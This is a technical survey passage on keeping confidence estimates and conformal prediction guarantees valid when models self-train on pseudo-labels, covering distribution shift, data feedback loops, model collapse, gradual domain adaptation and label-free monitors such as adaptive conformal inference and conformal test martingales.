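In *TTCL*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) directly measured calibration under this kind of training. Their models write a confidence between 0 and 1 after each answer. One reward encourages answers that match the majority, and another penalises the squared distance between the stated confidence and a target. They compared two targets. The first is 1 if the answer matches the majority and 0 otherwise, and the second is the share of sampled answers that agree with the answer. If 12 of 32 samples give the majority answer, its target is 1 under the first and 0.375 under the second.

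The table gives accuracy for Qwen3-4B, with ECE (in percentage points) in brackets. AMC and AIME24 are sets of competition mathematics problems, and NQ is a set of factual questions.

| Confidence target | AMC | AIME24 | NQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 59.4% (38.3) | 20.4% (73.9) | 8.6% (85.9) |
| Match with the majority | 74.4% (15.8) | 26.7% (59.5) | 10.9% (83.6) |
| Share of agreeing samples | 77.8% (9.1) | 28.3% (6.5) | 10.6% (15.5) |

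Training towards the majority label did not increase ECE here, but the model stayed severely overconfident on the two harder sets. The share of agreeing samples was a much better target. Rewarding agreement with the majority without a confidence target kept the accuracy gain but gave much worse calibration than the full method.

The share of agreeing samples would also become misleading if Zhang and colleagues kept recomputing it from the latest model. Rewarding agreement raises the share, which raises the confidence target, until every sample gives the same answer with confidence near 1. They therefore take their targets from a slowly updated record of past answers, in which each epoch contributes only 1%. After 40 epochs, the starting model's answers still have 67% of the weight. Like entropy matching, the method relies mostly on how uncertain the model was at the start.

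The confidence loss that the method minimises is provably within 2ε of the ideal one, where ε is the average gap between the share of agreeing samples and the true probability that the answer is correct. Measuring ε requires labels, and it may be large when a model makes the same mistake in most of its samples. The correction can also make a model underconfident. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, accuracy rose from 37% to 50%, but mean confidence fell from 86% to 17%.

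In reinforcement learning, wrong pseudo-labels are one source of overconfidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that rewarding whole answers for correctness is another, even when the reward uses true labels. The reward favours concentrating probability on successful answers and has no term for stating uncertainty accurately.

Better accuracy does not show that a model's confidence has remained calibrated. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* found that rewarding low entropy improved accuracy on five benchmarks, and took this as evidence that the model was well calibrated overall. The gain shows that confidence tends to be higher on correct answers, but that can be true even when every confidence is far too high. The same paper warns that overconfidence can make the method fail catastrophically.

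As with other forms of self-training, the conformal guarantee still holds after majority-vote training if the calibration and test questions enter the pool in the same way, but the prediction sets may be very large.

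## Distribution shift caused by the model

The word "drift" covers three changes that need different remedies. The inputs may change, for example when a wildlife camera moves from a forest to a field. The relationship between inputs and labels may change, for example when doctors redefine a disease and the same scan leads to a different diagnosis. Retraining may also change the model's scores while the data stay the same.

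Self-training always changes the scores. If nothing else changes, a new threshold computed from held-out true labels restores coverage, as it did for the fine-tuned language models. Self-training changes the inputs only if the model's output affects which inputs come next, such as when the camera saves only the pictures that the model labels confidently.

Self-labelling does not change the true labels, since a fox is still a fox if the model labels it a dog. It does change the recorded labels, which now follow the model's rule, and someone comparing old and new records could mistake this for a change in the world. Predictions can also change the outcome itself, but only if people act on them. For example, drivers may fill a road because a traffic app predicted it would be empty.

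### Weighting the calibration scores

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, restore the coverage guarantee by weighting the calibration scores. The weight of an input is

w(x) = (density of x among the new inputs) / (density of x among the calibration inputs).

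For calibration inputs x₁, …, xₙ and a new input x, the procedure is as follows.

1. Add up all n + 1 weights, w(x₁) + … + w(xₙ) + w(x).
2. Give each calibration score a share equal to its weight divided by this total.
3. Give the new input's share to a score of infinity, because its true-label score is unknown.
4. Add up the shares from the lowest score upwards. The threshold is the first score at which the sum reaches 1 − α.

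With equal weights, every share is 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the usual one.

Suppose half of the calibration pictures were taken by day and half at night, but 80% of the new pictures were taken at night. Each night picture then has a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each day picture has a weight of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. With two calibration pictures of each kind and a new night picture, the weights add up to 5.6.

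| Point | Score | Weight | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Day | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Night | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Night | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| New night picture | ∞ | 1.6 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

For 60% coverage, the threshold is 0.8 with weights and 0.5 without them. For 75% coverage, the weighted threshold is infinite for a new night picture but 0.8 for a new day picture, because a day picture puts a smaller share of the weight at infinity.

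The proof adapts the ranking argument. It treats all n + 1 labelled points as known, but not which one is new. The probability of each arrangement is a product of input densities and of label probabilities given the inputs. The label probabilities are the same whichever point is new, so they cancel, and each point's probability of being the new one is proportional to its weight. The new score therefore lies at or below the weighted threshold with probability at least 1 − α.

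Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections, choosing test points so that some inputs became more common. With a target of 90%, coverage averaged 82.2% without weights and 90.8% with the correct weights. Weighted coverage also varied more between random splits of the data, because the threshold depended mostly on the heavily weighted points. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of points is (Σw)²/Σw², which is 2.9 for the four calibration points in the table.

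In *Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift*, Pournaderi and Xiang (2024) bound how far coverage can fall for an unlucky calibration set. With m calibration points and weights of at most B, one term of their bound is proportional to B/√m, so if B doubles, m must quadruple to keep that term constant.

The team has to know the weights or estimate them from many unlabelled inputs. It also needs calibration data of every kind that may occur among the new inputs. Suppose a fixed model filters the camera's pictures, keeping only those with confidence above 0.95. A team with true labels for unfiltered pictures can calibrate for the filtered ones by giving zero weight to everything below the cut-off. A team with labels only for filtered pictures cannot calibrate for unfiltered ones, because it has no scores for the pictures that were removed.

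### Inputs chosen with the model's help

These weights assume that the distribution of new inputs does not depend on the labelled data. *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem* (Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives an example where this is false. A protein engineer measures a property of n proteins, such as brightness, trains a model on the results and uses it to propose a new, better protein, so the proposal depends on the measurements.

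They call this feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps.

1. Draw n training points independently from one distribution.
2. Let these points determine a new distribution of inputs, by any rule that ignores their order.
3. Draw the test input from the new distribution, and draw its label by the same rule given the input as before.

Their method extends full conformal prediction. For a new protein x and a candidate label y, it works as follows.

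1. For each training point i, build a dataset that leaves out point i and includes (x, y).
2. Train the model on this dataset and work out the distribution from which the engineer would then have drawn a new protein.
3. Divide the density of this distribution at xᵢ by the original density at xᵢ. The result is the weight of point i. Its score comes from the same model.
4. Compute the weight and score of (x, y) in the same way, from the model trained on the actual n points.
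5. Keep y if its score is at most the weighted (1 − α)-quantile of all n + 1 scores.

Each weight reflects how likely the engineer would have been to propose protein i if it had been the new one. An engineer who knows both the original sampling distribution and the rule for proposing proteins can compute the weights exactly.

In general, the method trains n + 1 models for every candidate label. With 96 training proteins and a grid of 111 candidate labels, that is 10,767 models. For ridge regression, 97 models are enough, because each prediction is a linear function of the candidate label.

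A team with more data can hold out a calibration set instead. The trained model and the distribution of proposals are then fixed, so the ordinary weights for covariate shift apply. This is also the practical choice for self-training, since calibration requires no retraining.

Fannjiang and colleagues tested the full method on two fluorescent proteins that differ at 13 positions. Earlier researchers had measured all 8,192 combinations, so the true brightness of every proposal was available. The probability of proposing a protein was proportional to exp(λ × predicted brightness), so a higher λ favoured proteins with high predicted brightness more strongly. Coverage for blue fluorescence stayed close to the 90% target and reached at most 92.4%. However, with few training proteins and a high λ, many intervals included every brightness in the dataset.

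The intervals helped in choosing λ. For red fluorescence, the proposals' predicted brightness kept rising with λ, but above λ = 2 the intervals widened so quickly that fewer of them lay entirely above the brightness of an existing protein.

Fannjiang and colleagues also used a neural network to design shell proteins for viruses that deliver gene therapy, and held out 10,000 data points for calibration. Coverage was very close to 90% at every λ, but at the highest λ more than 17% of the prediction sets were infinite.

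### Feedback over many rounds

If an engineer measures the new protein, adds it to the data, proposes another and repeats the process, each new input may depend on all the earlier points, but the distribution of labels given an input stays the same. Prinster, Stanton and colleagues (2024) call this multistep feedback covariate shift in *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution*.

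Suppose we know the n + t points present after round t but not their order. The probability that a particular point came last is the total probability of all orders ending with that point, divided by the total probability of all orders. Prinster and colleagues prove that using these probabilities as weights gives valid coverage for any joint distribution with a density. The general formula is impractical because it has (n + t)! terms and requires knowing the density.

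Multistep feedback is more manageable because the label probabilities cancel and the order of the first n points doesn't matter, which leaves (n + 1)(n + 2)…(n + t) terms in round t. With n = 32, there are 33 terms in the first round but more than 52 million in the fifth. Full conformal prediction may also need a separate model for every term and candidate label.

As a shortcut, Prinster and colleagues use only the factors from the last d rounds. With d = 2, the fifth round requires 1,332 terms. The resulting weights are approximate, so the exact guarantee no longer applies.

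With ridge regression on the fluorescent proteins, the shortcut with depth d = 2 kept coverage above the target for all five rounds, while standard conformal prediction and the one-round method both fell below it. With a neural network, depths of 3 and 4 maintained coverage for ten rounds, but some intervals were infinitely wide. Limiting how strongly the model could favour particular proteins made the intervals finite and still maintained coverage.

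They also tested active learning, which obtains true labels for the inputs where the model's predictions are least certain. With d = 3, coverage stayed at the target for 70 rounds, but it fell with the other methods, including one that adjusts its error level after each true label.

### Why pseudo-labels break the weights

All these methods rely on the label probabilities cancelling. They cancel in protein design because a laboratory measures every protein, and in active learning because a person or an experiment supplies each label. Pseudo-labels come from the model, so their probabilities given the input differ from those of real labels and do not cancel.

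Suppose that 60% of a certain kind of blurred picture show foxes and 40% show dogs, but the model labels all of them "fox". A blurred picture labelled "dog" must have a true label, because the model never assigns that label to these pictures. Exchanging it with a pseudo-labelled one would produce an arrangement with probability zero. Weighting by input cannot fix this, because the pseudo-labelled pictures of this kind include no "dog" labels to give more weight.

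The general theorem of Prinster and colleagues still applies when a fixed model supplies every calibration label, but the resulting prediction sets are useless. Every calibration label then matches the model's answer, so a pair whose label differs from that answer can only be the new point. For each such candidate label, all the weight falls on the new point and the threshold is infinite. The prediction set therefore includes every label except possibly the model's answer.

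The weights remain valid if pseudo-labels affect only training and the team calibrates on held-out true labels.

### A bound for unknown shifts

If the shift is unknown, the loss of coverage may still have a limit. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, give each calibration point a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen without looking at the data. They prove that

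coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σᵢ wᵢDᵢ / (1 + Σᵢ wᵢ).

Dᵢ measures how much the joint distribution of the n + 1 scores changes, in total-variation distance, when calibration point i and the new point swap places. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

If the model is fixed and the points are independent, Dᵢ is at most 2dᵢ − dᵢ², where dᵢ is the distance between the distribution of point i's score and that of the new score. Suppose there are 300 calibration points, 100 from each of three years, and the distances for those years are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.01. Then Dᵢ is at most 0.19, 0.0975 and 0.0199, respectively. The table shows what the bound gives for a 90% target.

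| Weights, oldest year to latest | Maximum loss | Coverage at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 10.2 points | 79.8% |
| 0.1, 0.3, 1 | 4.8 points | 85.2% |
| 0, 0, 1 | 2.0 points | 88.0% |

Ignoring the older years gives the best bound but leaves only 100 points to set the threshold. These figures are worst cases, since a shift of the same size could instead raise coverage, for example if labels have become easier to predict.

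The same bound applies when calibrating on labels from a fixed model. The total-variation distance between the distributions of inputs with pseudo-labels and inputs with true labels is exactly the error rate β. With β = 10%, the bound allows a loss of up to 19 percentage points, nearly twice the 10 points from the union bound.

A team running a self-training loop seldom knows the distances Dᵢ, because each one depends on the true-label scores of new inputs, which the team usually lacks. If earlier calibration points have influenced the model, swapping one of them with the new point may also change the model and every score. Dᵢ then depends on the joint distribution of all the scores, and one run of the loop provides only a single sample from that distribution. Memorisation can bring Dᵢ close to 1, in which case the bound gives no useful limit.

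### Loops through shared data

A model can also influence its successors through data that other people publish. For example, some users of an image-tagging model might post pictures online with its tags, and the developer might later collect those pictures to train the next version. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) analyses a process in which each round adds m human-labelled examples and k examples labelled by the latest model to the dataset. The developer then retrains on everything collected so far. The inputs come from the same distribution in every round.

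Taori and Hashimoto track a statistic such as the share of pictures labelled "female". They call a training method consistently calibrated if the statistic's average over the model's labels is within δ of its average over the training data, however those data are labelled. This property concerns an average over a dataset, so it differs from confidence calibration and conformal calibration.

If δ does not increase as the dataset grows, they prove that the bias, measured against human labels, never exceeds δ(m + k)/m. The formula follows from the long-run balance. Let b be the bias of the model's labels. Eventually the model supplies a fraction k/(m + k) of all labels, so the training data have a bias of bk/(m + k). If the next model adds δ, the bias stays constant when

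b = δ + bk/(m + k), and therefore b = δ(m + k)/m.

The limit is 2δ if the model supplies half of the new labels and 5δ if it supplies 80%.

The size of δ depends on how the model chooses labels. Suppose two thirds of a group of indistinguishable pictures show nurses and one third show doctors. A model that always gives its top label labels every picture "nurse", so δ is 1/3. If it draws labels from its probabilities instead, two thirds of the labels are "nurse", which is the right proportion, but 4/9 of the individual labels are wrong instead of 1/3.

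Drawing labels from the model's predicted probabilities could also help conformal prediction. If those probabilities were correct, an input paired with a drawn label would have the same distribution as an input paired with its true label, and the usual threshold would be valid. But self-training often pushes the probabilities too close to 0 or 1.

In Taori and Hashimoto's first experiment, half of the pictures showed dogs, and the dataset grew from 50,000 to 500,000 images over 90 rounds. When the model supplied 80% of the new labels, the share of images it labelled "dog" rose by 0.8 percentage points and its accuracy rose by 1.6 points. When it supplied half of the new labels, the "dog" share rose by 0.3 points and accuracy by 2.4. The bias grew even though accuracy improved. The growth was small, although these networks always gave their top label. This fits earlier evidence that when networks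 fit their training data perfectly, their predictions reproduce the mix of labels among images they can't tell apart.

The bias was much larger for pictures of activities in which about 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of these people "female", which makes δ about 0.2. The bound soon exceeded 100%, so it set no useful limit. After 16 rounds, the share labelled "female" was 97% when the model supplied 80% of new labels and 95% when it supplied half.

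The third experiment fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to complete sentences, and compared top-p sampling with beam search, which looks for the most likely text. Taori and Hashimoto counted quotation marks as a rough sign of repetition. Over 13 rounds, the average count per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The rise with beam search exceeded the theoretical limit, perhaps because Taori and Hashimoto estimated δ from the first model alone, which can give too low a value.

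Training for five times as many epochs stabilised the count with beam search, reducing its final value to 0.8, because the overfitted model behaved more like a sampler. But overfitting also made the model much worse at modelling language. Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts new text, rose from 32 to 599.

### Model collapse

In these loops, people still supply the inputs. When a model instead generates whole examples for its successor, the inputs can also lose variety, which may lead to model collapse. Much of the dispute about this danger concerns whether the original data are kept. Replacing them with generated data does far more damage than adding generated data to them.

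A very simple model estimates the share p of foxes among 100 animals, then generates 100 new animals, each a fox with probability p, as training data for the next model. If each new set replaces the last, chance moves the share up or down in every round. Once a set contains no foxes, no later model can generate one. On average, p(1 − p), which measures variety, falls by 1% per round, so about 37% of it remains after 100 rounds and less than 1% after 500.

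If the sets accumulate, the t-th set makes up 1/t of the data. That round then loses, on average, a fraction 1/(100t²) of the variety, and the losses from all rounds after the first total about 0.6% of the variety in the first set. Critics of the more alarming predictions argue that accumulation is the realistic case, because real data remain available after generated data are added.

Accumulation is less effective against errors that are always in the same direction. If no new human labels are added, the more detailed form of Taori and Hashimoto's bound allows the bias to grow without limit, though slowly. With 20,000 original examples and 5,000 model-labelled ones per round, the bound after 100 rounds is about 4δ. If the model's labels replaced the whole dataset each round, the same reasoning would give 101δ.

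The benefit also depends on how much of the accumulated data the developer uses. In a variant of the dog experiment, the network trained on only 50,000 randomly chosen images in each round, and the bias grew more than when it trained on the full dataset.

### Self-training under gradual shift

Inputs can also change for reasons unrelated to the model, and self-training then carries the model's errors from one period to the next. Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, train a model on labelled data and then self-train it on a series of unlabelled batches, each slightly different from the last.

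One dataset contains photographs of high-school students from 1905 to 1973, with labels only up to 1935, and the model predicts each student's gender. Another contains handwritten digits rotated by angles that increase from 0 to 60 degrees. The table shows accuracy on the final batch.

| Training after the labelled data | Photographs | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 32% |
| Self-training on the final batch only | 77% | 33% |
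| Self-training on all batches together | 79% | 38% |
| Self-training on one batch after another | 84% | 88% |

Small steps help because most points remain on the correct side of the decision boundary. If the model is a linear classifier whose weights have length at most R, training favours a boundary at least 1/R from the points. If every point then moves by at most ρ, and ρ is less than 1/R, points that were outside that margin keep their correct pseudo-labels, and the next model can learn a new boundary from them.

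Kumar and colleagues prove that the ramp loss after one step is at most

2/(1 − ρR) × the previous loss + the lowest achievable loss on the new batch + a sampling term,

with high probability, if the proportions of the classes stay the same. The sampling term shrinks as the batch grows.

If ρ is a fifth of the margin, the first factor is 2.5. The other two terms are zero if perfect classification is possible at every step and unlabelled data are unlimited. A loss of 1% can then grow to at most 2.5%, 6.3%, 15.6% and 39% over four steps. The same limits apply to the error rate β, so if the team calibrates on pseudo-labels for 90% coverage, the lower bound of 1 − α − β falls from 89% to 51% over the four steps.

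These limits are pessimistic for many datasets, but the loss can grow exponentially. Kumar and colleagues construct a sequence in which the loss doubles every two steps until it reaches at least 50%, even with unlimited unlabelled data. Without shift, the loss after T rounds of self-training is at most T + 1 times the initial loss, but one round can still double it, whereas leaving the model unchanged would not increase it.

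*Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022) and *Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2023) prove bounds that grow only linearly with the number of steps. These results can be compatible with the example of exponential growth because the loss cannot exceed 1. The doubling therefore soon stops, and a bound that adds enough at each step can stay above the loss throughout.

Under stronger assumptions, errors need not accumulate. Kumar and colleagues consider two classes, each a round Gaussian cloud, and assume unlimited unlabelled data. If the first classifier is close enough to the best one and the clouds move slowly enough, an idealised form of self-training finds the best classifier at every step.

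In practice, gradual self-training also needs regularisation. Without it, a model can fit its own pseudo-labels by enlarging its logits without moving the decision boundary. When Kumar and colleagues switched off regularisation, accuracy fell from 84% to 46% on the digits and from 83% to 77% on the photographs, and more data did not close the gap.

Hard pseudo-labels worked better than soft ones, which gave 44% accuracy on the digits and 80% on the photographs. Hard labels provide the gradient the model needs to adapt to the shift. Sharpening is therefore useful when the distribution shifts, although it causes overconfidence on unchanged data.

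For gradual self-training to work, each input has to move only a short distance at each step. Kumar and colleagues also made a sequence of 20 batches by gradually replacing upright digits with digits turned by 55 to 60 degrees. Each batch differed from the previous one in only 5% of its images, but those images turned by about 55 degrees at once. Gradual self-training reached 33.5% accuracy, hardly better than the 33.0% from self-training on the final batch alone.

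The conformal bound depends on total-variation distance, which can rank the two sequences in the opposite order. The distance between consecutive batches is small when 5% of the digits turn sharply, but the distance between the batches of images can be close to 1 when every digit turns by three degrees, even though self-training works well there. Coverage may still fall only slightly under the three-degree rotation, because the bound depends on the scores, which such a small rotation may barely change.

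## Detecting failure while the model is running

A threshold becomes outdated when the model or its inputs change, so a team needs to detect these changes. After deployment, the team usually sees new inputs and the model's pseudo-labels for them, but few true labels. It can use the inputs and pseudo-labels to detect that something has changed, but cannot tell from them whether coverage has fallen without further assumptions.

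### What unlabelled data cannot show

When the true labels change but the inputs do not, a test that uses only the inputs and pseudo-labels is no more likely to raise an alarm than if nothing had changed. For example, doctors may redefine a disease while a hospital's scans stay the same. The model then gives the same pseudo-labels with the same confidence as before, and self-training on them produces the same new model. If the team limits false alarms to 5%, the test therefore detects the failure at most 5% of the time.

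*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves that nobody can work out an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on new inputs without assumptions about the shift, even with perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and of the new inputs. The assumptions must be strong enough to determine the probability of each label given each input.

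Two common assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose half of the labelled pictures show foxes and half show dogs, and 90% of the foxes and 30% of the dogs are red. The model labels every red animal "fox" and every other animal "dog", so it is right on 80% of the pictures. In the new pictures, the share of red animals falls from 60% to 36%.

The unlabelled pictures fit covariate shift and label shift equally well. Under covariate shift, a red animal is still a fox 75% of the time and a grey one is still a dog 87.5% of the time, so accuracy rises to 83%. Under label shift, each species keeps its mix of coat colours but the proportions of the species change, so foxes must make up only 10% of the new pictures, and accuracy falls to 72%.

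### What label-free monitors assume

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reviews ways to estimate performance without current labels, and notes that they commonly assume covariate shift. One of these methods reweights labelled source data to match the new inputs, as in weighted conformal prediction.

Garg and colleagues use the model's confidence instead. On labelled source data, they choose a confidence cut-off so that the share of inputs below it equals the model's error rate. The share of new inputs below the same cut-off is their estimate of the new error rate. These estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods across many kinds of shift, but the method assumes a fixed classifier.

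Self-training can inflate this estimate. Suppose the model is wrong on 20% of the source inputs, which puts the cut-off at 0.70, and 35% of the new inputs fall below it, so the estimated accuracy is 65%. If the team then self-trains on the new inputs until only 10% fall below 0.70, the estimate rises to 90%, even if no predicted label has changed. Recomputing the cut-off for the new model on held-out source data helps only if the model's confidence rises equally on source and new inputs.

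*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) found that performance estimates based on average confidence generally got worse as the distribution of pseudo-labels shifted. A method that used the class proportions of the training labels as its reference was more stable, with most of its errors below 0.1. That reference is misleading if the true class proportions change.

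Other monitors run continuously. *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024) presents one that estimates the model's errors with a second model. It is designed to raise an alarm only when those errors increase, while limiting the rate of false alarms. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) extends this approach to a model that keeps updating, and uses the model's uncertainty in place of labels.

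Each method has an assumption that its own data cannot check.

| What the team monitors | What must hold | A failure it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighted source errors | Each input keeps its label probabilities | Doctors redefine a disease |
| Share of inputs with low confidence | Low confidence is as common as errors | The model becomes surer of its errors |
| Errors predicted by a second model | New errors resemble earlier ones | A new kind of animal that looks like a fox |
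| Uncertainty of an updating model | Uncertainty rises with the error rate | Self-training lowers uncertainty but not errors |
| Pseudo-label proportions | True class proportions stay the same | As many foxes become "dog" as dogs become "fox" |

### Adaptive conformal inference

If the true label arrives after each prediction, the team can correct its prediction sets without assuming anything about the shift. In *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, Gibbs and Candès (2021) adjust a working error level αₜ at every step.

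1. Compute the prediction set for input t with the threshold for error level αₜ.
2. Observe the true label. Let errₜ be 1 if the set missed it and 0 otherwise.
3. Set αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ), where γ is the step size.

A miss lowers the error level, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises the level slightly. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and a hit raises it by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

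After T steps, the share of misses differs from α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT).

The proof adds up the updates, which gives αₜ₊₁ = α₁ + γ Σ(α − err) after t steps. The error level αₜ cannot move far outside the range 0 to 1. If it drops below 0, the set contains every label and cannot miss, so the next update raises it. If it goes above 1, the set is empty and must miss, so the next update lowers it. The sum is therefore bounded, and dividing by γT gives the result.

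With α₁ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the bound is 18 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 1.8 after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of data, including one an opponent chooses, even if the model changes between steps. In a test on share prices, adaptive conformal inference kept coverage of Fannie Mae's volatility near 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while coverage with a fixed error level was well below that.

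The guarantee applies only to average coverage over the long run. A procedure that repeatedly returns the full set of labels nine times and then an empty set once has 90% coverage. Angelopoulos and colleagues analyse a variant that adjusts the threshold directly. They show that a constant step size makes coverage swing between values near 0 and near 1 infinitely often, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Shrinking the step size at a suitable rate removes the swings if the distribution of scores stabilises.

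### Pseudo-labels as feedback

If the team has no true labels and uses the model's top label in step 2, the theorem still applies because it holds for any sequence of labels. The share of sets that miss the top label therefore approaches α. With the usual scores, this means true coverage cannot exceed 1 − α in the long run and may be lower, as in ordinary calibration on pseudo-labels.

The earlier example used a two-label classifier with evenly spread confidence and 75% accuracy. The loop leaves 10% of its prediction sets empty and reports 90% coverage, but true coverage is 70%. If the true labels then change so that the model is right only half the time at every level of confidence, true coverage falls to 45%. The loop still reports 90% because the inputs and pseudo-labels stay the same, so the threshold does not move.

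The reported figure also doesn't reflect changes in confidence. If self-training makes the model more confident in its top labels, fewer sets exclude them, and the loop raises αₜ until 10% of the sets are empty again. Recording αₜ shows that confidence has changed, but not whether the model is right more often.

Random label noise usually has the opposite effect. Xi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction*, study the case in which a label drawn uniformly from all the classes replaces the true one with probability ε. If the average set contains a share m of all the labels, long-run coverage exceeds the target by about

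ε/(1 − ε) × (1 − α − m).

With a noise rate of ε = 0.05, 100 classes, five labels per set and a 90% target, coverage is about 94.5%. On ImageNet with 15% noise, the uncorrected method exceeded its 90% target by 8.4 points and produced sets of 171 labels. A correction that uses the known noise rate reduced the excess to 0.2 points and the set size to 13 labels. This correction, like others for random noise, does not suit pseudo-labels.

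A few true labels are more useful here than many pseudo-labels. *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning* (2024) extends adaptive conformal inference to cases where each step has only some probability of receiving a true label. If the team updates only on the labelled steps, the bound applies to those steps, with their number in place of T. Labelling a random 1% of 100,000 inputs therefore gives a bound of 18 points, the same as 1,000 fully labelled steps.

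The update also requires only whether the set contained the true label, not the label itself. For example, a reviewer can say whether a list of three diagnoses includes the right one. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) considers a similar case, in which the true label becomes known only if it is in the prediction set.

### Conformal test martingales

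Adaptive conformal inference corrects coverage but does not raise an alarm. A conformal test martingale does, by tracking the winnings from a series of bets against exchangeability. The explanation below assumes true labels and a fixed model.

1. Score each new point with its true label.
2. Compute its p-value, which is the share of all scores so far, including the new one, that are at least as large as the new score.
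3. Start with a wealth of 1 and multiply it by a factor that is large when the p-value is small. One choice is (1 − 0.8p)/0.6.
4. Raise an alarm if the wealth reaches 20.

A p-value of 0.05 multiplies the wealth by 1.6, a p-value of 0.5 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 0.95 multiplies it by 0.4. Seven p-values of 0.05 in a row raise the wealth from 1 to 27.

If the scores are exchangeable and have no ties, the rank of the newest score is equally likely to take any value, whatever the ranks of the earlier ones. Each p-value is then independent of the earlier ones and the bet is at best fair, so the wealth does not grow on average. If the wealth starts at 1, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, by Ville's inequality. The team can therefore check the wealth after every point for as long as it likes, and the total probability of a false alarm is still at most 5%.

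The p-values are independent only if the team adds each new score to the set that later scores are compared with. If the team instead compares all new points with one fixed calibration set, an unrepresentative set skews every p-value, so they are no longer independent.

An alarm is evidence that the data are no longer exchangeable, which is not always harmful. If the martingale's wealth grows because scores are unusually high, this suggests that the model is getting worse. But if the scores use pseudo-labels, the martingale can only detect a change in the inputs or the model's confidence. If the model updates between points, its scores can also change while the data stay the same, and the 5% limit on false alarms no longer applies automatically.

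### When the monitor and the learner share scores

In *The Premise Is the Problem*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when the same errors drive both the updates and the martingale. They studied forecasts of weather, traffic, electricity use and two other series. Three fixed models each predicted the next 96 values, and a small adapter learned from the true values, as they became known, how to correct the forecasts. Because these labels were correct, the experiments separate the effect of shared feedback from that of wrong labels.

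Forecasts made one step apart share 95 of their 96 true values. A single unusual value therefore raises up to 96 consecutive scores and produces a long run of small p-values, even if nothing has changed. The correlation between scores k steps apart is (96 − k)/96.

To isolate this effect, they simulated data with no distribution shift and fixed the scoring rule at the truth. Each simulation had 60 runs, so a valid martingale should raise at most three false alarms on average. With fresh noise for every forecast, two or three runs crossed the alarm level, depending on random tie-breaking. When the forecasts reused overlapping values, 58 or 59 crossed it. With a learning adapter, the overlap raised the count from one or two to 54 or 55. Using only forecasts made 96 steps apart restored the guarantee for the fixed scoring rule, but they could not prove the same for the learning adapter.

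Learning can also cause false alarms without any overlap. In another simulation, the adapter was still estimating the noise level when monitoring began. As the estimate improved, the scores drifted upwards, and every run raised an alarm even though the data had not changed. Holding the estimate fixed reduced the false alarms to between one and three runs in 60, and a longer warm-up removed them.

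On the real series, the martingale crossed the alarm level in all 180 runs. Exchangeable scores would have produced at most nine crossings on average. This does not show that adaptation caused the alarms, because the martingale also crossed in all 45 runs that used errors from the fixed models, which had no adapter. On four of the five series, the dependence was present before any adaptation. Real series may also contain genuine changes.

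Adaptation can also hide a real change. After Han, Li and colleagues introduced a sustained shift, the adapter absorbed it within 96 steps, while the fixed model's scores were still 14 to 17 times their normal level after 2,000 steps. A related detector raised an alarm within 960 steps in 28 of 45 runs when it used the fixed model's errors, and in none when it used the adapted model's. It raised no alarms in the 45 matching runs without a shift. To catch such changes, a team can keep a frozen copy of its model and score new labels with both versions.

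Automatic responses to alarms added to the damage. Resetting the adapter's uncertainty after an alarm was alone enough to make its errors explode on the weather series. When the adapter received true values immediately, the full response diverged in 60 of 450 runs, compared with one without the reset. Under two realistic schedules for receiving true values, the adapter was less accurate than the fixed model in 29 of 30 comparisons. These results come from one main type of adapter and five series, so the rates may not carry over to image classifiers. The dependence could still arise there if a team scores the same labelled images again after every update.

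### Monitors for test-time adaptation

Test-time adaptation updates a model on unlabelled inputs as they arrive, often by making its predictions more confident. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024) use a martingale to guide this self-training in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*. They assume that a corruption such as blur changes the image but not the probabilities of its labels.

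The method first records the entropy of the original model's predictions on held-out source inputs. For each new input, u is the share of these source entropies that are no larger than the new input's entropy. Without a shift, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The method then multiplies its wealth by 1 + e(u − 0.5), where e, the size and direction of the bet, depends only on earlier inputs.

The bet also sets a training target for the model. With e = 1 and u = 0.9, the wealth grows by 40%, and a formula derived from the bet lowers the target from the 90th percentile of source entropies to the 85.5th. A training step then slightly lowers the entropy on that input. Without a shift, e stays near zero and the model hardly changes.

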